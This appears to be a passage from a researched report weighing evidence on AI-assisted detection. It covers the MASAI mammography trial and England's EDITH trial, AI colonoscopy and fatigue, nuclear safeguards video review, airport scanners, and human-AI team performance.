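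The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

The results for the whole trial come from Hernström and colleagues and from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Specificity is the share of healthy women who weren't recalled.

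| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Test sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The researchers counted readings rather than hours, so the time saved also depends on whether a reading takes longer with the software.

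### What "non-inferior" means

The trial mainly tested whether cutting the number of readings would leave more interval cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with two readers. The rate in the AI group was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that interval is below the 20% limit, so the AI arrangement counts as non-inferior.

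The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The data are therefore also compatible with no change or a modest increase, so they don't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Some experts have nevertheless treated the 12% reduction as an established benefit. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), called it a clinically relevant improvement.

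The 20% margin is also a judgment about what is tolerable. At the Swedish rates, it would allow about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women screened. A programme short of radiologists might be more willing to accept that risk than a well-staffed one.

The rise in test sensitivity is statistically significant, but sensitivity can rise even when no interval cancers are prevented. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, yet the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers to find, so about 65 of the extra cancers had no counterpart in the other group within two years. Some of these probably grow slowly and were found early. Others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), and chance may explain part of the gap. They all raise test sensitivity. If the AI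 group had found its 76 extra cancers but had as many interval cancers as the other group, test sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring, because Hernström and colleagues report no increase in the least aggressive in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue. But among invasive cancers, the number of lowest-grade cancers rose the most, from 67 to 100. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is more cautious, because the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. The next round of screening should help settle the question, because if AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer left to find in that round.

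The most impressive result is that a radiologist working with the software found 76 more cancers than two radiologists did, while recalling only seven more healthy women. A looser criterion alone would probably have caused many more false alarms. When the Norwegian radiologists became stricter over a long batch, they avoided about 37 false alarms for each cancer they failed to flag, although these were individual radiologists' flags rather than recalls. The combination therefore seems to have been better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

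But MASAI tested one AI product with one make of mammography machine, and most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced. The software dates from 2021, so current products may do better.

### Results from other programmes

Several large studies without random assignment also found more cancers with AI. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they recalled slightly fewer women when using AI. However, the radiologists could choose whether to use the software, so the two sets of mammograms may have differed in other ways.

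Denmark's programme found 7.0 cancers per 1,000 women before it introduced AI and 8.2 afterwards. It also had fewer false alarms, and its reading workload fell by a third. An evaluation by NHS Grampian in Scotland found 10.4% more cancers, but SelectScience's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) notes that the evaluators included the software's developers.

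Other gains were smaller. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, that included about 71,500 women in total. In these studies, one radiologist with AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. Both studies tested the two arrangements on the same women, which makes the comparison more reliable than comparing different groups.

Older software for reading mammograms did worse. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 43 American screening centres, seven of which had introduced software that marked suspicious areas. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no measurable gain in cancers found. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues analysed more than 600,000 American mammograms and found that sensitivity was 85.3% with such software and 87.3% without it. Radiologists who worked both with and without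 the software found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. These programs were much less accurate than current AI, but most American centres had adopted them before anyone knew whether they helped.

Hospitals have also used software to watch patients' records for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested one widely used model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

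Good test results are therefore a poor substitute for trials at work. The European breast imaging society's *ESR Essentials* cites a review in which AI clearly outperformed radiologists reading test sets, but did only about as well as radiologists had done in real screening. One possible reason is that people read differently in experiments, as the Boston radiologists did.

### Britain's larger trial

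EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening, should provide better evidence. The £10 million trial began in England in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes three arrangements. In the first, two people read each mammogram, as they do now. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts the mammograms into those read by one person and those read by two, much as in MASAI. About 30 centres will each use all three arrangements, with one chosen at random for each clinic day. At least one person will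 still read every mammogram.

EDITH's comparison of the two AI arrangements could explain why MASAI's gain was so much larger than the 4% to 5% in the other Swedish study and the Hungarian one. Hernström and colleagues suggest MASAI may have benefited from different software, or from showing radiologists the scores and marks while they read. Each EDITH centre will use the same AI product in both arrangements, so the product can't explain a difference between them.

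EDITH's researchers will regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Their first analysis will not include interval cancers, because counting those takes three years of follow-up. They will have about 220,000 women in each group, four times as many as in MASAI, so they should eventually measure the effect on interval cancers roughly twice as precisely.

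The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the current need for more radiologists.

### Does AI help because people get tired?

MASAI shows that AI can improve screening, but not that it does so by offsetting boredom or fatigue. If software had restored the Norwegian radiologists' 200th reading to the level of their 10th, detection on that reading would have risen by 11%, and by less earlier in the batch. In MASAI, detection rose by 29%, although the confidence interval starts at 9%. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from cancers that even alert radiologists miss. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite having two readers.

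The rarity of cancer is a more promising explanation. Hernström and colleagues wanted the risk scores to change radiologists' expectations, so that radiologists would miss fewer cancers in high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. Cancer could be much less rare among the high-risk images. If four fifths of the cancers found in the AI group were among the 3,800 mammograms that scored 10, radiologists found cancer in about 7% of those mammograms, compared with 0.6% of all mammograms.

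However, the same scores could make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer the software rated as low-risk, and in MASAI nobody else would read that mammogram. The trial introduced the scores, the marks and the single reading together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Hiding the scores from a random half of the radiologists would test the scores' effect directly.

EDITH may reveal more about tiredness, because its researchers plan to record how long people have been reading and how many mammograms are in each batch. If AI mainly helps because readers get worse over time, its advantage should grow as a session goes on.

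### Colonoscopy late in the day

*Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined two randomised trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy from a hospital in Wuhan, China, with 1,780 patients in total. The researchers divided each morning and afternoon into an early and a late part. Without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 13.7% of patients in the early parts and 5.7% in the late parts. With AI, the figures were 23.0% and 22.1%.

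The trials tested two different programs. One marked possible growths on the screen. The other monitored the doctor's technique and warned when the camera was moving too fast or had slipped past part of the bowel. This difference weakens the apparent evidence that a machine was making up for human fatigue.

| Help from AI | Adenomas found early | Adenomas found late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
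| Marks growths | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Monitors technique | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

With the marking program alone, detection still fell by more than 10 percentage points, though with only 268 patients the fall could be due to chance. Detection did not fall when doctors had the program that monitored their technique. The marking program doesn't tire, but it can't mark a growth that the camera never shows, so the late decline may have come partly from hurried examinations rather than failing attention.

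The trials randomly assigned patients to AI, but not to a time of day. Patients examined late in the day were less likely to be there for routine screening and more likely to have come because of a suspected problem, which may have affected how many had adenomas. The adjusted figures account for this and several other differences, but can't account for everything. Some groups were also very small. In the last hour of the afternoon, doctors without AI found no adenomas, but they examined only 54 patients.

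Later studies haven't reproduced the pattern. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025), four Danish centres alternated two weeks with AI and two weeks without. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, comparing each doctor's first three patients of the day with later ones.

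| Study | Early, no AI | Late, no AI | Early, with AI | Late, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 13.7% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Lagström and colleagues | 46.7% | 46.3% | 57.7% | 61.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | 39.4% | 40.9% | 49.9% | 39.9% |

In Denmark, AI helped both before and after noon, even though doctors working without it showed no afternoon decline, so its benefit can't have come from reversing one. In Montreal, AI helped only with the early patients. Huang and colleagues suspect alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to the software's prompts after seeing many of them. If they are right, the software caused a decline that the doctors didn't have without it. But the study wasn't randomised, and a fall in detection doesn't prove that doctors were ignoring alerts.

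The three studies suggest that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, but they don't suggest that it does so mainly by protecting them from fatigue. Polish doctors who had become used to AI may have lost some skill, but that is a separate concern because none of these studies tested what happens when the software is later taken away.

Better schedules may also prevent the late decline where it occurs. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which it disappeared when doctors worked three-hour shifts, had 45 minutes for each colonoscopy, or saw at most six patients in four hours. They object that busy hospitals often can't work this way. AI may therefore be a more practical remedy, but the objection doesn't show that it is the only one.

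### Nuclear safeguards: less video to watch

The largest reported saving in labour in this field comes from nuclear safeguards. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that its new tool for reviewing surveillance video cuts the number of events that inspectors must examine closely by 98%, from 700 to 11 over six months. Inspectors help train the tool, then test it at length before using it.

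The centre also claims that the tool still finds everything that matters, but it gives no miss rate. The 98% figure measures only how much footage the tool discards. A tool that discarded 98% of footage at random would miss almost everything important.

Accuracy may well have improved. An inspector with 11 events to examine can give each one far more attention than an inspector with 700. But the extra attention helps only with the events that the tool selects, and the inspector probably won't see a relevant event that the tool discards. The miss rate before automation is also unknown.

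Inspectors could measure the tool's miss rate by staging events and checking whether the tool selects them. They would need to stage about 300 events, and the tool would need to find every one, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such events. They could also compare the tool with the manual review it replaces by giving the unfiltered video to inspectors who don't know which events are staged.

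Staged events can test only what their designers think of. Software may struggle to distinguish unfamiliar activity from suspicious activity, a difficulty identified at a 2020 IAEA workshop cited by Smartt and colleagues. A new but legitimate maintenance procedure could set off alarms, and a state that knew which activity the software classified as routine could try to disguise the theft of nuclear material as that activity.

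Nuclear safeguards inspectors often check spent fuel by leaning over a storage pool with a viewing device while a colleague writes down what they report. Interviewees told Smartt and colleagues about tired eyes and copying errors. According to Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, the IAEA has successfully field-tested a floating robot that photographs the fuel instead. The agency expects the robot to save time and hopes it will also make the measurements more accurate.

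### Airports rarely publish their results

Airports automated part of their monitoring long before hospitals adopted modern AI. At many airports, scanners flag checked suitcases that might contain explosives, and people look only at the flagged images. A bomb that the scanner misses will therefore usually reach the aircraft without anyone having looked at its image. Governments keep the scanners' detection rates secret because publishing them would help attackers, so outsiders cannot tell how many bombs this system would miss.

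For cabin baggage, the published evidence comes mostly from manufacturers' own figures and from experiments with simulated checkpoints. The experiments support automatic second searches, but results could differ at real checkpoints, which have queues, passengers and much rarer threats. Airports could already test this by switching the software on and off for randomly chosen shifts and comparing how many hidden test items screeners find and how many harmless bags they search. They would need covert tests with physical objects as well as fictional threats added to the scanned images, because a detector might not analyse a weapon that another program has inserted.

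### Are people and AI better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to improve on people's results when people were better than the AI, but to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times.

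The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested AI that is now far out of date. Many also used volunteers with little practice at the task, so the average can't be used to predict how a trained radiologist will do with current software. But the pattern suggests that as machines improve, a person who can overrule them could become a source of errors as well as a safeguard.

Later work has shown that the benefit of automation depends on the kind of task. Sánchez's review concludes that AI improved doctors' performance in well-defined detection tasks such as mammography and colonoscopy. In the only randomised trial it found of open-ended diagnosis, doctors scored only slightly better with GPT-4 (76%) than without it (74%), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

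Doctors benefited more from the same model, GPT-4, in a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues that tested treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Both trials used written cases and a model that is now several generations old. Even so, judging an adversary's intentions is more like diagnosing a patient from mixed evidence than finding a tumour in an image, so success in mammography may not carry over to judging intentions.

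MASAI is consistent with the meta-analysis. It compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and human-AI combinations usually do well in that comparison. It didn't test whether the software would have done even better without a radiologist. AI doesn't decide alone in EDITH either, but the trial's researchers plan to run several AI systems on the stored mammograms afterwards, which will show how accurate each would have been by itself.
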